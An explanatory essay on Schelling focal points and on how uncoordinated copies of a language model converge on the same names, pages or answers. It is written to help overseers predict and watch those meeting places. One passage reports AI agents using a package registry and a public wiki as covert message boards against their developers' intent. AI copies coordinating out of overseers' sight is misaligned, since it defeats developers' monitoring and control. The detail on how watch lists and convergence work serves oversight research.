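# Anticipating the Focal Points That Uncoordinated Copies of a Model Would Choose

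## Focal points and why copies of one model share them

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people choose because it stands out, when they are trying to match others they cannot talk to. It is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who illustrated the idea with a question. Suppose you have to meet somebody in New York, but nobody has told you where, you have no earlier understanding, and you cannot communicate with each other. The other person has the same instructions. Where do you go, and at what time of day?

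In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) put this puzzle to an "unscientific sample" of respondents. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The sample was small (about forty people answered most of the puzzles), and Schelling suspected that its location, New Haven, Connecticut, had influenced the result.

Shared experience almost certainly led many of Schelling's respondents to choose Grand Central as a place to meet in New York. In Steelman's interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005), Schelling recalled that many of them were students. In the 1950s most male students in New England attended men's colleges and most female students attended women's colleges, so couples met in New York, where their trains all went to Grand Central. When he tried the question on later students, they almost never gave that answer.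 He first thought of the question on a drive across the country, after he and two friends lost each other in San Antonio. They spent an afternoon separately working out where they would meet if it happened again in another city, and all three chose the main post office. The town hall and the main police station met most of the same criteria, since every city has exactly one of each and any police officer can direct you there. But each of the three had given his mother a list of cities where he would collect mail, and the mail went to the main post office.

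Copies of an AI model have much more in common than a group of friends does. Each copy is a running instance of the model, with the same weights (the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model responds) but its own context and no shared memory. Developers now run hundreds or thousands of copies of one language model at once (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026, *More than Independent*). If copies that can't communicate still pick the same web page, file name or time, their overseer has reason to want to know the pick in advance. The overseer is whoever is responsible for the copies' conduct, usually the developer or the company deploying the model, and sometimes an outside investigator.

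### The pure coordination game

Game theorists call the New York problem a pure coordination game because the players win by making the same choice and do not care which one it is. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two players face the same list of *n* options. Each player gets a payoff of one if their choices match and zero otherwise.

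The standard tool for forecasting play is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices at which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains why economists trust it. If everybody believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would want to depart from it, so the players could not all go on believing it. When a game has a single equilibrium, this reasoning gives a definite prediction. But the pure coordination game has *n* equilibria in which neither player randomizes, one for each option on the list. Both players going to Grand Central is an equilibrium, and so is both going to a particular lamp post in Queens. The payoffs are identical, so the reasoning gives no grounds for expecting one over the other.

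A player who ignores what the options are called can only choose at random. Ballestero and colleagues prove that choosing uniformly at random is the only strategy that stays the same however the options are relabelled. With *n* options, it wins with probability 1/*n*, and no other strategy guarantees more. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) note in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that if two players must each name a number from 1 to 100, only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match. Yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

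The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten looked for a natural rule that would select one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. According to Myerson, Schelling replied that any theorist could regard their own selection rule as self-enforcing once everyone had accepted it. The rule would then work by becoming a focal point itself. In a pure coordination game, the payoffs don't distinguish one way of coordinating from another, so a rule based only on payoffs falls back on choosing at random.

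The prediction therefore has to come from outside the payoffs. Anything in the players' surroundings or history that draws their attention to one equilibrium may lead them to expect it, and so to play it. Schelling's list of possible clues includes analogy, symmetry, accidental arrangement, and "who the parties are and what they know about each other". He particularly emphasized uniqueness. In one of his experiments, the players had to meet somewhere on a map that showed many crossroads but only one house. Eleven people picked the house, and four picked four different crossroads.

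For a forecaster, then, the labels that the standard theory throws away are most of the evidence.

### What the copies share

People playing these games face a regress. Where I should go depends on where you will go, which depends on where you expect me to go, which depends on where you think I expect you to go. They resolve it by choosing an option that both recognise as obvious. Copies of one model can match without reasoning about each other's expectations.

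The copies have the same weights and usually share much of their prompt, including the developer's standing instructions, the description of the available tools, and often the task. They differ in their context, which is everything a particular copy has read and written so far, such as the files it opened and the errors it ran into. They also differ by chance, because a language model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each token from a probability distribution, according to the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Sampling temperature controls how random those draws are, with lower temperatures concentrating them on the most likely tokens. Even at a temperature of zero, responses are not fully deterministic, according to the developer documentation of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

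Ballestero and colleagues formalize the consequence by treating a model as a function that takes an input and returns a probability for each option. Two copies are the same function, so with the same input and no randomness, they must return the same answer. This earns the highest possible payoff in a coordination game, even if neither copy does any reasoning about the other. With some randomness, they match often but not always. Across 16 models, two copies of the same model that had a reason to match did so 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. Raising the temperature lowered the match rate, and lowering the temperature raised it.

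A copy could also match its counterpart by reasoning about what it would choose itself and assuming the counterpart will choose the same. Models do write out reasoning about what others would choose. But when Ballestero and colleagues told models that the other player was an identical copy, their written reasoning changed considerably while their choices hardly changed. This suggests copies match mostly because they are alike, and much less because they know they are alike.

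The prompt still matters, because the most obvious answer to a question can differ from the most obvious answer for matching somebody else. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes an earlier experiment that shows this in people. When asked to name a year, many people gave the year of their birth. When offered money for giving the same answer as an anonymous partner, most named 1990, the year of the experiment. An overseer who wants to know which answer copies would converge on has to ask them under conditions that give them the same reasons for choosing as the real task would.

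### Default salience and precedent

An option is salient if it stands out from the others. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), defined salience as uniqueness in some conspicuous respect. He stressed that a salient option need not be good and could even be uniquely bad, as long as everyone notices it and expects the others to notice it too.

Tan and colleagues separate two sources of salience for copies of a model. Default salience is what stands out to a copy from its prompt and weights alone, before it sees anything another copy did. The everyday counterpart is Schelling's couple who lose each other in a department store and both walk to the lost-and-found counter, though neither has ever met anybody there. (It only works if the store has one such counter.)

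An option gains salience from precedent when others have visibly chosen it before. Lewis's example is a telephone call that cuts out. Last time you happened to call back while I waited, so when the line drops again, I wait again. The precedent works even if we first succeeded by luck. But a precedent can be ambiguous. Suppose I placed the first call and you called back, and today you place the call and the line drops. By that precedent, either you should call back, because you did last time, or I should, because last time the person who had received the call was the one to call back. Lewis answers that precedents help because people mostly notice the same analogies and ignore the same ones.

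Copies can follow precedent only if they can read a trace that another copy left, such as notes on a shared page. At the first meeting no such trace exists, so they have to rely on default salience, which doesn't require one. If a model absorbed a thousand stories of people meeting under station clocks during training, those stories are precedents in Lewis's sense, but they count here as default salience because their effect is in the weights and every copy has it from the start.

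### The match probability

The match probability is the chance that two copies choosing independently pick the same option. If a copy chooses the first option with probability p₁, then two copies both choose it with probability p₁ × p₁. Adding up over all the options gives the sum of the squared choice probabilities:

M = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

If each copy chooses among three options with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two copies choose the same option with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, compared with 0.33 if all three options were equally likely. Most of the 0.46 comes from both copies choosing the favourite. A lower temperature concentrates choices on the favourite even more. If each option is a single token, halving the temperature changes the three probabilities to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the match probability rises to 0.65.

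The probability that copies of two different models match is a sum of products rather than squares, with the first model's probability for each option multiplied by the second model's. Suppose a second model chooses among the same three options with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the reverse of the first model's. Two copies of the second model also match with probability 0.46, but a copy of the first model matches a copy of the second with probability 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.21.

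Tan and colleagues measured such a case. Their copies could read and write pages on a wiki with no search function and no list of pages, so two copies met only if they typed exactly the same title, capital letters included. The subject was the share of workers in construction jobs in various US states. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B, chose these titles, each after the name of the state:

| Title | Share of Gemma 3 27B's choices | Share of Qwen3-8B's choices |
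|---|---|---|
| Construction Employment Share | 76.4% | 3.5% |
| Construction Share | 23.6% | 11.6% |
| construction occupation share | none | 51.3% |
| construction share | none | 12.3% |
| ten other titles together | none | 21.4% |

Two Qwen copies match with probability 0.30, two Gemma copies with probability 0.64, and a Qwen copy and a Gemma copy with probability 0.054. A copy that looks under the wrong title finds an empty page, even though any person would read the four named titles as the same.

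The mixed pair does worse partly because of algebra. The average of the two same-model match probabilities, minus the mixed-pair match probability, equals half the sum of the squared differences between the two models' choice probabilities, which is never negative. So, averaged over the two models, copies of the same model match at least as often as a mixed pair does. But one model can still match the other more often than it matches itself. For example, a model that splits its choices 0.6 to 0.4 between two options matches itself with probability 0.52, and matches a model that always takes the first option with probability 0.6.

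The product formula also applies to two copies of one model whose contexts have diverged, because for this purpose they behave like two slightly different models.

### The overseer's task

Convergence is often harmless and sometimes the goal. Aharon and colleagues give the example of search and rescue, where drones and planning software may have to converge on a missing person's last known location without time to confer. An hour later, the same team might need its members to spread out, and their similarity would then be a disadvantage. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran copies of 13 models against each other in games with no communication. Identical reasoning helped when the copies had to choose the same action, but when the best outcome required different actions, copies of several of the smaller models kept choosing the same one and ended up near the worst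 possible result.

Convergence becomes a problem when the developer wanted the copies to work separately. Sometimes the only loss is diversity. Ballestero and colleagues analyse a theoretical labour market in which two firms use AI agents to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If one agent concentrates on CVs and the other on cover letters, 73% of each firm's hires are highly productive, compared with 69% if both concentrate on the same documents. The agents in that example break no rules, but copies do when they use a common place to pass information they were supposed to keep apart. In 2026, for example, AI agents used a package registry and a public wiki as message boards against their developers' intent.

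The overseer predicts the copies' choice by listing the likely places, names or times with a probability for each, and tests the prediction by comparing those probabilities with what fresh copies, or the deployed ones, go on to choose. The overseer can act on the prediction by closing a predicted place, occupying it before the copies arrive, or adding it to a watch list of places, names or times to monitor.

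The overseer's predictions can be useful without covering every choice. In the three-option example, a watch list of the two most likely options covers 90% of individual choices but 98% of the matches between two copies (0.45 out of 0.46), because two copies seldom both pick an unlikely option. The same list gives much less assurance with a hundred copies, because about ten of them would pick the third option and so match each other.

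Unlike Schelling with his students, an overseer with access to the model can also give the same weights the same prompt a thousand times and count the answers. It is harder to reproduce what each copy had read by the time it chose, including anything that other copies had left for it to find.

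## How far human focal points can be predicted

Schelling doubted that anybody could find a focal point by analysis alone. According to the American Economic Association, he likened it to having a computer work out whether a joke is funny, since the answer depends on the players' culture and their relationship. Later experiments suggest that he was too pessimistic about simple cases. When one item in a short list is plainly different from the rest, a forecaster can usually name the most popular answer before anybody plays. Predicting how popular that answer will be is harder, and small changes to the game can lead people to choose a different one.

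### Theories of how people match

Level-k theory starts with level-0 behaviour, which is what people would do if they gave no thought to the other player's reasoning. A level-1 player expects the other to behave that way and chooses the best reply. A level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on, though most people seem to stop after a few steps. In the related cognitive hierarchy theory, each player expects to meet a mixture of all the lower levels instead of only the one directly below.

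In a pure coordination game, every level of reasoning gives the same answer. If London is the English city that people most often think of, a level-1 player says London to match them, and a level-2 player says London to match level 1. So the theory predicts that people who are trying to match will converge on whatever people most often choose when they aren't trying to, but the forecaster has to find out what that is some other way.

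In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) distinguish three kinds of salience. An option has primary salience for you if it is the one that comes to mind, and secondary salience if you expect it to come to the other player's mind. It has Schelling salience if players reach it by looking for a rule that would lead them to the same answer if both used it.

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed a theory of this last kind of thinking, called team reasoning. A team reasoner asks which rule would serve both players best if both followed it, and then follows it.

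Level-k theory and team reasoning make different predictions when several options are attractive and one isn't. Suppose you and a stranger must order the same dish from a menu of three curries and a plate of plain toast. If diners didn't have to match anyone, 32% would order the first curry, 31% the second, 30% the third and 7% the toast. Level-k theory predicts that players will choose the most popular curry, provided they can tell which one it is. They probably can't, and if they split evenly among the three, they match only a third of the time. A team reasoner orders the toast, because the rule "order the dish that isn't a curry" leads everybody to the same dish.

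Team reasoning still needs a stock of rules that both players would think of. The computer scientists Sarit Kraus, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Maier Fenster proposed four in 2000, which Aharon and colleagues later used to sort people's choices:

- **Uniqueness:** choose the only option that has some property, such as the only red door in a street.
- **Uniqueness complement:** choose the only option that lacks a property the others share, such as the only door without a number.
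- **Centrality:** choose the option in the middle.
- **Extremeness:** choose the largest, the smallest, or one at the end.

The two uniqueness rules overlap, because lacking a number is also a property. All four rules give the forecaster candidates but no probabilities, since they don't specify how many people will follow each rule. For a number from 1 to 100, extremeness suggests both 1 and 100, while centrality suggests 50. The number 51 is equally close to the middle of the range, but people presumably prefer 50 because it is round.

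### Pick, guess and coordinate

To test these theories, experimenters need to know what people would choose if nobody were trying to match. They ask separate groups the same questions, because someone who had answered one version might repeat that answer in the next. People in the "pick" group choose an answer. People in the "guess" group try to guess the choice of a randomly assigned participant. People in the "coordinate" group try to give the same answer as a partner who is also trying to match them.

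The pick group's answers show primary salience, and the guess group's show secondary salience. If cognitive hierarchy theory is right, coordinators should give much the same answers as guessers, because both are trying to name the pickers' favourite. If coordinators agree on an answer that pickers and guessers both rarely give, they must have reached it some other way, and team reasoning is the obvious candidate.

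Comparing pickers with coordinators does not always show whether the coordinators are level-1 players or team reasoners. In the experiment by Mehta and colleagues in which most coordinators named the year 1990, people also had to name a city in England. Many pickers gave their home town, while most coordinators, who were paid for matching, said London. But London may also have been the most common answer among the pickers, since their home towns were probably spread over many places. In that case a level-1 player and a team reasoner would both say London.

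Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran two experiments to separate the theories, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. Around 50 participants took part, with 14 multiple-choice questions for each city and all three instructions. The researchers scored agreement with a coordination index, which is the match probability for two different people drawn at random from a group. If *n* people answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is

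CI = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

If 50 people split 25, 15, 5 and 5 over four options, the index is 850/2,450, or 0.35. This is slightly lower than the sum of squared shares, 0.36, because the index excludes pairs of a person with themselves. Multiplying the index by the number of options makes it comparable between questions with different numbers of options. Random choice then scores about 1, and this example scores 1.39.

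One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. A breakdown by Aharon and colleagues gives some idea of how people chose. In Amsterdam, pickers and guessers leaned towards extremeness, but coordinators moved towards the uniqueness complement (the toast rather than the curry) and matched more often, as team reasoning predicts. In Nottingham, people used most of the rules but rarely the uniqueness complement. The breakdown is rough, since a language model assigned the answers to the four rules and an answer could fall under more than one. Each city also had its own set of questions, so the difference may come from the questions rather than the people.

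Some successful coordination can also be explained without team reasoning. If I have no idea what you will do, I might treat all your options as equally likely and choose whatever pays me best on that assumption. In a game where one meeting place pays more than the others, we would both go there. If every place pays the same, the assumption gives no guidance. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, designed games in which this shortcut and team reasoning lead to different choices. The players' choices were inconsistent with the shortcut.

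A forecaster therefore can't apply one theory everywhere. A forecaster using cognitive hierarchy theory would survey pickers and predict their favourite. That might have worked for one of these experiments, but it would have missed much of what happened in the other.

### Predicting choices from a picture

Researchers who use level-k theory often choose level-0 behaviour by intuition, or adjust it until it fits the choices they want to explain. In *Predictable Effects of Visual Salience in Experimental Decisions and Games*, Li and Camerer (2021) took it from the Salience Attentive Model, an algorithm that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The model is a neural network trained on images and records of where people looked in the first few seconds. It gives each pixel in a new image a salience score between zero and one. Li and Camerer kept its default settings, so they could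 not tune the scores to the players' choices.

Li and Camerer tried the algorithm on a map from Schelling's book, in which two parachutists land in different spots and must find each other. Seven of the eight people Schelling asked chose to meet at the bridge. Li and Camerer offered 61 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, a dollar for matching, and 59% chose the bridge. The algorithm rated the bridge and a fork in the road as the most salient features. It gave almost no weight to a spot marked "x", which 25% of the students chose, perhaps because an x marks buried treasure on many maps.

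Li and Camerer then gave other people a written list of the ten most prominent places, without the map, and again rewarded matching. This time 49% chose "x on the map", 14% chose the small house near the pond, and only 5% chose the bridge. A forecaster who predicted the bridge because it was the favourite on the map would have been wrong 95% of the time.

Their larger experiment used pictures of cities, faces, social scenes and nature, along with abstract art. Each player had six seconds to click on a spot, and a pair won if circles drawn around their two clicks overlapped. Random clicks would have matched 7.1% of the time. On average, the players trying to match chose spots at the 87th percentile for salience within the picture.

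The algorithm also partly predicted how often people would match. Li and Camerer counted the separate peaks of salience in each of 40 pictures and compared the count with the match rate. Pictures with one peak had match rates of about 75%, and those with seven had about 20%. The correlation was −0.57, so the number of peaks accounts for only about a third of the variation between pictures, which is still useful for an estimate that needs no data from players. The number of peaks also doesn't capture what players learn from one another. Players who saw the other person's click after each round matched 64% of the time, compared with 35% for those who didn't, even though every round had a new picture.

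The same kind of prediction is possible when one player wants to avoid a match. In the hide-and-seek version, the seeker wins if the circles overlap and the hider wins if they don't. The only equilibrium is for both to choose every location equally often, which would give seekers a 7.1% win rate. Seekers actually won 9% of the time, and this rate didn't change when Li and Camerer multiplied the payments by ten or, in a separate group, removed the time limit. Hiders and seekers both overused the most salient tenth of the picture, and most of the seekers' extra wins came from there. Salience affected choices much less than in the matching game, though. Hiders chose spots at the 53rd percentile for salience on average, and seekers at the 61st.

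Li and Camerer then tested whether they could carry a prediction from one game to the other. They fitted a cognitive hierarchy model to the hide-and-seek choices, with the algorithm's scores guiding level-0 players, and used it unchanged to predict the matching choices. They measured accuracy by log-likelihood, which is closer to zero when the model assigns higher probability to the choices people made. The transferred model scored −2,176, while a model trained on matching games scored −1,943, so some of the information carried over. The transferred model mainly erred by underestimating how strongly the most salient spots attract people who want to match. An overseer who made the same mistake would expect too little convergence.

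Visual salience doesn't predict every sort of choice. Li and Camerer also had people choose between two displays of fruit, after teaching them how much money each kind of fruit was worth. With ten seconds to decide, people chose the more valuable display 85% of the time if it was also the more salient one, and 79% of the time if it wasn't. Without a time limit, the figures were 94% and 96%, and salience made no visible difference. When people played games presented as tables of numbers, the algorithm predicted well where they looked but was little use for predicting which option they chose.

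### Small differences in payoff

In the matching games described so far whose results are known, the players had no reason to prefer one successful match to another. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested what happens when they do. When payoffs were equal, salient labels led players to coordinate often. But when payoffs were even minutely asymmetric, so that each player slightly preferred a different match, the labels lost much of their effect and players often failed to match.

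In one of their games, about skyscrapers in Chicago, players imagine that they have been matched at random with a University of Chicago student and that each must decide where to go (the instructions are in the paper's *Web Appendix*). Anyone who knows the city could probably name the more famous of two towers, and if both players earn the same at either tower, they have only fame to guide their choice.

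A small bonus can spoil this if both players reason one step ahead. Suppose you earn slightly more if we meet at the first tower, and I earn slightly more if we meet at the second. I expect you to go after your bonus, so I go to the first tower. You expect me to go after mine, so you go to the second, and we miss each other. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich also favour an explanation based on level-k thinking. The pattern of failures varied in a complicated way with the size of the payoff difference, so a forecaster can't assume that a bigger difference means fewer matches.

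Talking doesn't remove the problem. The American Economic Association describes a 2014 experiment by Andrea Isoni, Anders Poulsen, Robert Sugden and Kei Tsutsui in which two players had 90 seconds to divide a set of disks worth money. They could bargain through a computer, but if both were still claiming the same disk at the end, neither got anything. Many pairs ended up in a standoff over the most valuable disk, with one player backing down just before time ran out. A disk's position on the board had no effect on who could claim it, but when the experimenters put the more valuable disks nearer to the left-hand player, that player earned 10% more on average over 72 matches. So the focal point, in which each player takes the disks on their own side, influenced the outcome but was far from deciding it.

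### Carrying a measurement from one game to another

*How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?* (Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden, 2014) is the clearest test of whether salience carries over from one game to another. The experiment used 280 students at the University of East Anglia and 36 rows of four or eight boxes. Each box contained a word, symbol or picture, and each row had one odd one out, as in "love", "hate", "detest" and "dislike". Some pairs of students played one series of games in which both tried to choose the same box and another in which both tried to choose different boxes. Other pairs played hide-and-seek, in which the seeker wins if they choose the same box and the hider wins if they don't. The table gives the share of choices that went to the odd one out. For hide-and-seek, it includes only choices made in the first role each player took.

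| Player's aim | Four boxes | Eight boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Both want to match | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Both want to differ | 22.8% | 15.4% |
| Seeker | 27.5% | 25.3% |
| Hider | 15.0% | 8.6% |
| Random choice, for comparison | 25.0% | 12.5% |

When players wanted to match, the uniqueness rule predicted their choices very well. The odd one out was the most popular choice in 35 of the 36 rows, and a majority chose it in 33. The one row where it was not the most popular choice was a list of place names. The researchers had meant Kabul to be the odd one out, but 17 of the 40 players chose Venice, while Kabul and Madagascar got 10 each.

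But the 79% is almost no help in predicting the other rows of the table. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues show that level-k theory can't easily predict those rows from it either. Since matching players mostly chose the odd one out, the theory implies that level-0 players favour it too. Suppose that level-0 players behave the same way in every role, which seems natural if they ignore strategy. A level-1 seeker then looks in the odd box, while a level-1 hider avoids it, as does a level-1 player who wants to differ. At level 2, only the player who wants to differ chooses the odd box, and at level 3 only the hider does. At level 4 all three choose it. So whatever the mix of levels, the share choosing the odd box, averaged over the three roles, should be at least a third. Allowing for mistakes lowers the minimum to 31.0% with four boxes and 27.6% with eight, but the observed averages were 21.8%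 and 16.4%.

Crawford (2018), in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, replied that the test asks too much. Even a naive player can tell a game of matching from a game of hiding, so there is no reason to expect the same starting point in both. He also argues that pure coordination games often set off team reasoning, which is a different kind of thinking from level-k. Crawford would prefer a hybrid theory that identifies which games lead people to reason in which way. He objects to some of the labels as well, one of which was "Hitler", because players may have feelings about them that have nothing to do with the game. (Hargreaves Heap and colleagues got very similar results when they kept only the neutral labels.)

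The dispute is also about how much a good fit proves. Crawford and Nagore Iriberri had earlier shown that a level-k model could reproduce the results of six hide-and-seek games. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues calculated that plausible versions of the model could have reproduced 7 of the 18 possible patterns, so they gave it little credit for reproducing the actual one. Crawford answers that this treats all 18 patterns as equally likely, and that none of the rival theories could produce the surprising pattern that did occur. Both points are reasonable, but a model can be the best available explanation of old results and still predict new ones poorly, particularly if the modeller has to decide what is salient each time.

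Wolff (2017), in *Elicited Salience and Salience-Based Level-k*, tried to settle that part by running nine experiments, each measuring salience in a different way. The results tended to resemble one another, which suggests that salience can be measured, but none resembled the pattern that the level-k model needs to explain hide-and-seek.

The dispute over level-k theory matters less to a forecaster than what Crawford and his critics agree on, which is that people choose differently when trying to match than when trying to hide. Crawford himself suspects that "a general theory of salience is not possible".

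### What a forecaster should measure

Without such a theory, the forecaster can use the rules to list candidates, but has to estimate their probabilities by watching people choose. The test should give the same instruction as the situation of concern, because many people asked just to pick an English city will name their home town. It should also present the options in the same form, since a bridge that stands out on a map may not stand out in a list. For copies of a language model, offering a menu of ten web pages is a different test from offering an empty address bar.

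The test should also have the same stakes as the real situation, including any small private advantage. If each copy's own task makes a different page slightly more convenient, a test in which all the pages are equally convenient may overstate how often the copies will meet. If the copies have a reason to avoid an overseer as well as to find each other, a test that rewards only matching leaves that reason out. When the forecaster isn't sure which conditions will apply, it is worth running the test under each and checking whether the favourite changes.

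## How strongly copies of a language model converge

Copies of one model give the same answer much more often than people do, even when they have no reason to match. But if two copies save their notes under the same file name nine times out of ten, an overseer still has to find out which name. This is harder than measuring how often they agree, because the most common answer can change with the copies' goal, the wording of the question or the order of a list.

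### Agreement with and without a reason to match

Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States 12 open questions, such as "name any city in the world". As in the earlier experiments on people, some participants only had to pick an answer, and others were offered a reward for matching a partner. This study added a third group, who were offered the reward for giving a different answer from their partner's. People could win a dollar, while the researchers just told the models that they would receive a reward. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction, with no memory of its other answers.

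The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer. Except in the last row, each model's partner is another copy of itself.

| Participants | Only picking | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Average of the 16 models | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 37% | 74% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 79% | 26% |
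| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Average over pairs of models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Most of the copies' agreement is there before anybody offers a reward. Among people, the reward more than doubles it.

The models behind this average differ widely. Copies of DeepSeek-70B matched twice as often when they had a reason to, while copies of Claude 4 Sonnet matched less often. Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the instructions, and its copies still gave the same answer 93% of the time when they were supposed to differ. An overseer can't safely apply one model's figure to another, especially as these answers date from November 2025 and developers have released several generations of models since.

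### What the copies agree on

On some questions, the models' favourite answer was the same whether or not they were trying to match. On others it changed completely. These shares pool the answers of all 16 models:

| Question | Favourite when picking | Favourite when trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Car manufacturer | Toyota (92%) | Toyota (98%) |
| Flower | Rose (71%) | Rose (95%) |
| City | Tokyo (45%) | Paris (53%) |
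| Geometric shape | Triangle (38%) | Circle (63%) |
| Letter | A (27%) | E (50%) |
| Positive number | 7 (37%) | 1 (79%) |

An overseer who asked the models to pick a number would put 7 and 42 on the watch list, since together they make up 70% of the picks. But they make up only 19% of the answers that models gave when trying to match. The overseer would probably leave out 1, which got only 6% of the picks. For car manufacturers, asking the models to pick would have given the right answer, as would asking them to match.

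An overseer's own sense of what is obvious doesn't reliably predict what the models will choose. The Americans who were trying to match each other's answers favoured Ford, New York and the letter A. The month they chose most often was November, with 36% of answers, presumably because they took part on 24 November, whereas the models chose January most often.

### Shared bias or coordination

If copies agree 58% of the time anyway, the 72% may not be coordination at all. Two people who love pizza will both name it when asked for a food, without thinking about each other. To separate shared bias from coordination, one can ask the same question with and without a reason to match. If only bias is at work, the agreement rate and the most common answer should be the same in both cases.

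Gemma 3 27B fits that description almost perfectly, but most of the other models don't. Their copies agreed more when trying to match than when just picking, and in nearly all of these models the copies agreed much less when trying to differ. The jump from 6% to 79% for the number 1 is even harder to explain as a bias towards that number, because the models rarely chose it when just picking.

The averages may also understate the effect of the reward. The matching instructions included the phrase "think thoroughly", but the picking instructions did not. When Ballestero and colleagues added this phrase to the picking instructions, agreement fell from 57% to 45% among the 14 models that were still available. The same models agreed about 73% of the time when trying to match. So when both sets of instructions include the phrase, the reward adds about 28 percentage points instead of 14.

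Bias still makes copies match too often when they need to differ. Copies asked to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random matched 12% of the time, compared with 27% for copies that were simply trying to differ. The latter evidently knew enough other answers to match less often than they did.

None of this proves that a copy works out what its partner will do. Copies can also share a habitual answer to the question "Which number would another model choose?" When the models had a reason to match, the share of their texts that included reasoning about the other player rose by 68 percentage points, but agreement rose by only 14. "Coordination" here therefore means that the answers shift in the direction that is rewarded, whatever process causes the shift.

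An overseer can decide which pages to watch without knowing whether copies arrive there because of a shared bias or because they are trying to choose the same page. But the reason matters when the overseer changes something. Removing the incentive to match should do little about a shared bias, since copies agree without one, though giving them different prompts or raising the temperature should weaken it. Choices that depend on the reward are more likely to change when the reward does, so the overseer would have to measure them again.

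### Questions already tested on people

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the 28 multiple-choice questions that people had answered in the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments. Each model answered every question 90 times under each instruction, 30 in each of three random option orders. The scores below are coordination indexes multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement on a five-option question scores 5. The Llama column combines the answers of three related models, and the Qwen column combines those of two.

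| City and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

As with the open questions, the models often agree when they are just asked to pick, and asking them to coordinate raises agreement only a little. People agree only about as often as chance when picking, and asking them to coordinate raises their agreement much more.

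When the researchers pooled seven models from three families (Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss), the models still beat people at picking and held their own in Amsterdam. In Nottingham, people were clearly better at guessing and coordinating. Restricting the pool to one family raised the scores substantially, because the answers varied less. (Aharon and colleagues write that people stayed ahead within each family on those two Nottingham tasks, which doesn't fit the scores they report for Llama.)

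A few questions produced the largest Nottingham gaps. One offered five times of the week. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers. Another offered a choice of winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. Nearly all the people trying to match chose money, and they scored 4.33. The models favoured chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.80 they got when only picking.

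The models' choices also depended on different features of the options than people's did. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. In the researchers' rough breakdown by the four rules for focal points, GPT-oss-120B's Nottingham answers clustered on central options, unlike people's. A sample that mixed people with GPT-oss-120B scored 0.87 lower on the Nottingham coordination questions than people alone.

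Aharon and colleagues ran the two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve performance and sometimes worsened it. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification but then chose the first option in the shuffled list. When one version of the test asked it to answer as somebody from Nottingham would, high effort often led it to choose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league. Longer reasoning gives a copy more reasons to choose an option, and its partner may come up with different reasons.

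### The order of the options

Because models often choose the first option, measured agreement depends on whether copies see the options in the same order. On a Nottingham question about four US states and Ontario, people who were trying to match mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whatever came first. Copies with this habit match every time if they all see the same list, but only about a third of the time if the three shuffled lists start with three different places.

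The wording can matter just as much. When Aharon and colleagues recommended choosing an option "entirely different from the others", the models chose Ontario almost every time. With another set of options, the same recommendation made them switch from chocolate to winning nothing, because it was the only option that wasn't a prize.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested the effect of order directly. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B had to collect eight targets, such as coloured balls, within ten steps. In one version they collected a target only if both chose it in the same step, and in another only if exactly one of them did. With ordinary instructions and the same list, the copies completed 96.7% of the games that required them to choose the same target and 40.7% of those that required them to choose different targets.

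The researchers then reversed the list for one copy. The copies completed none of the games in which they had to meet, but 94.7% of those in which they had to split up. Each copy had been choosing the target at the top of its own list, so the earlier 96.7% success rate mostly reflected agreement about position rather than about the targets.

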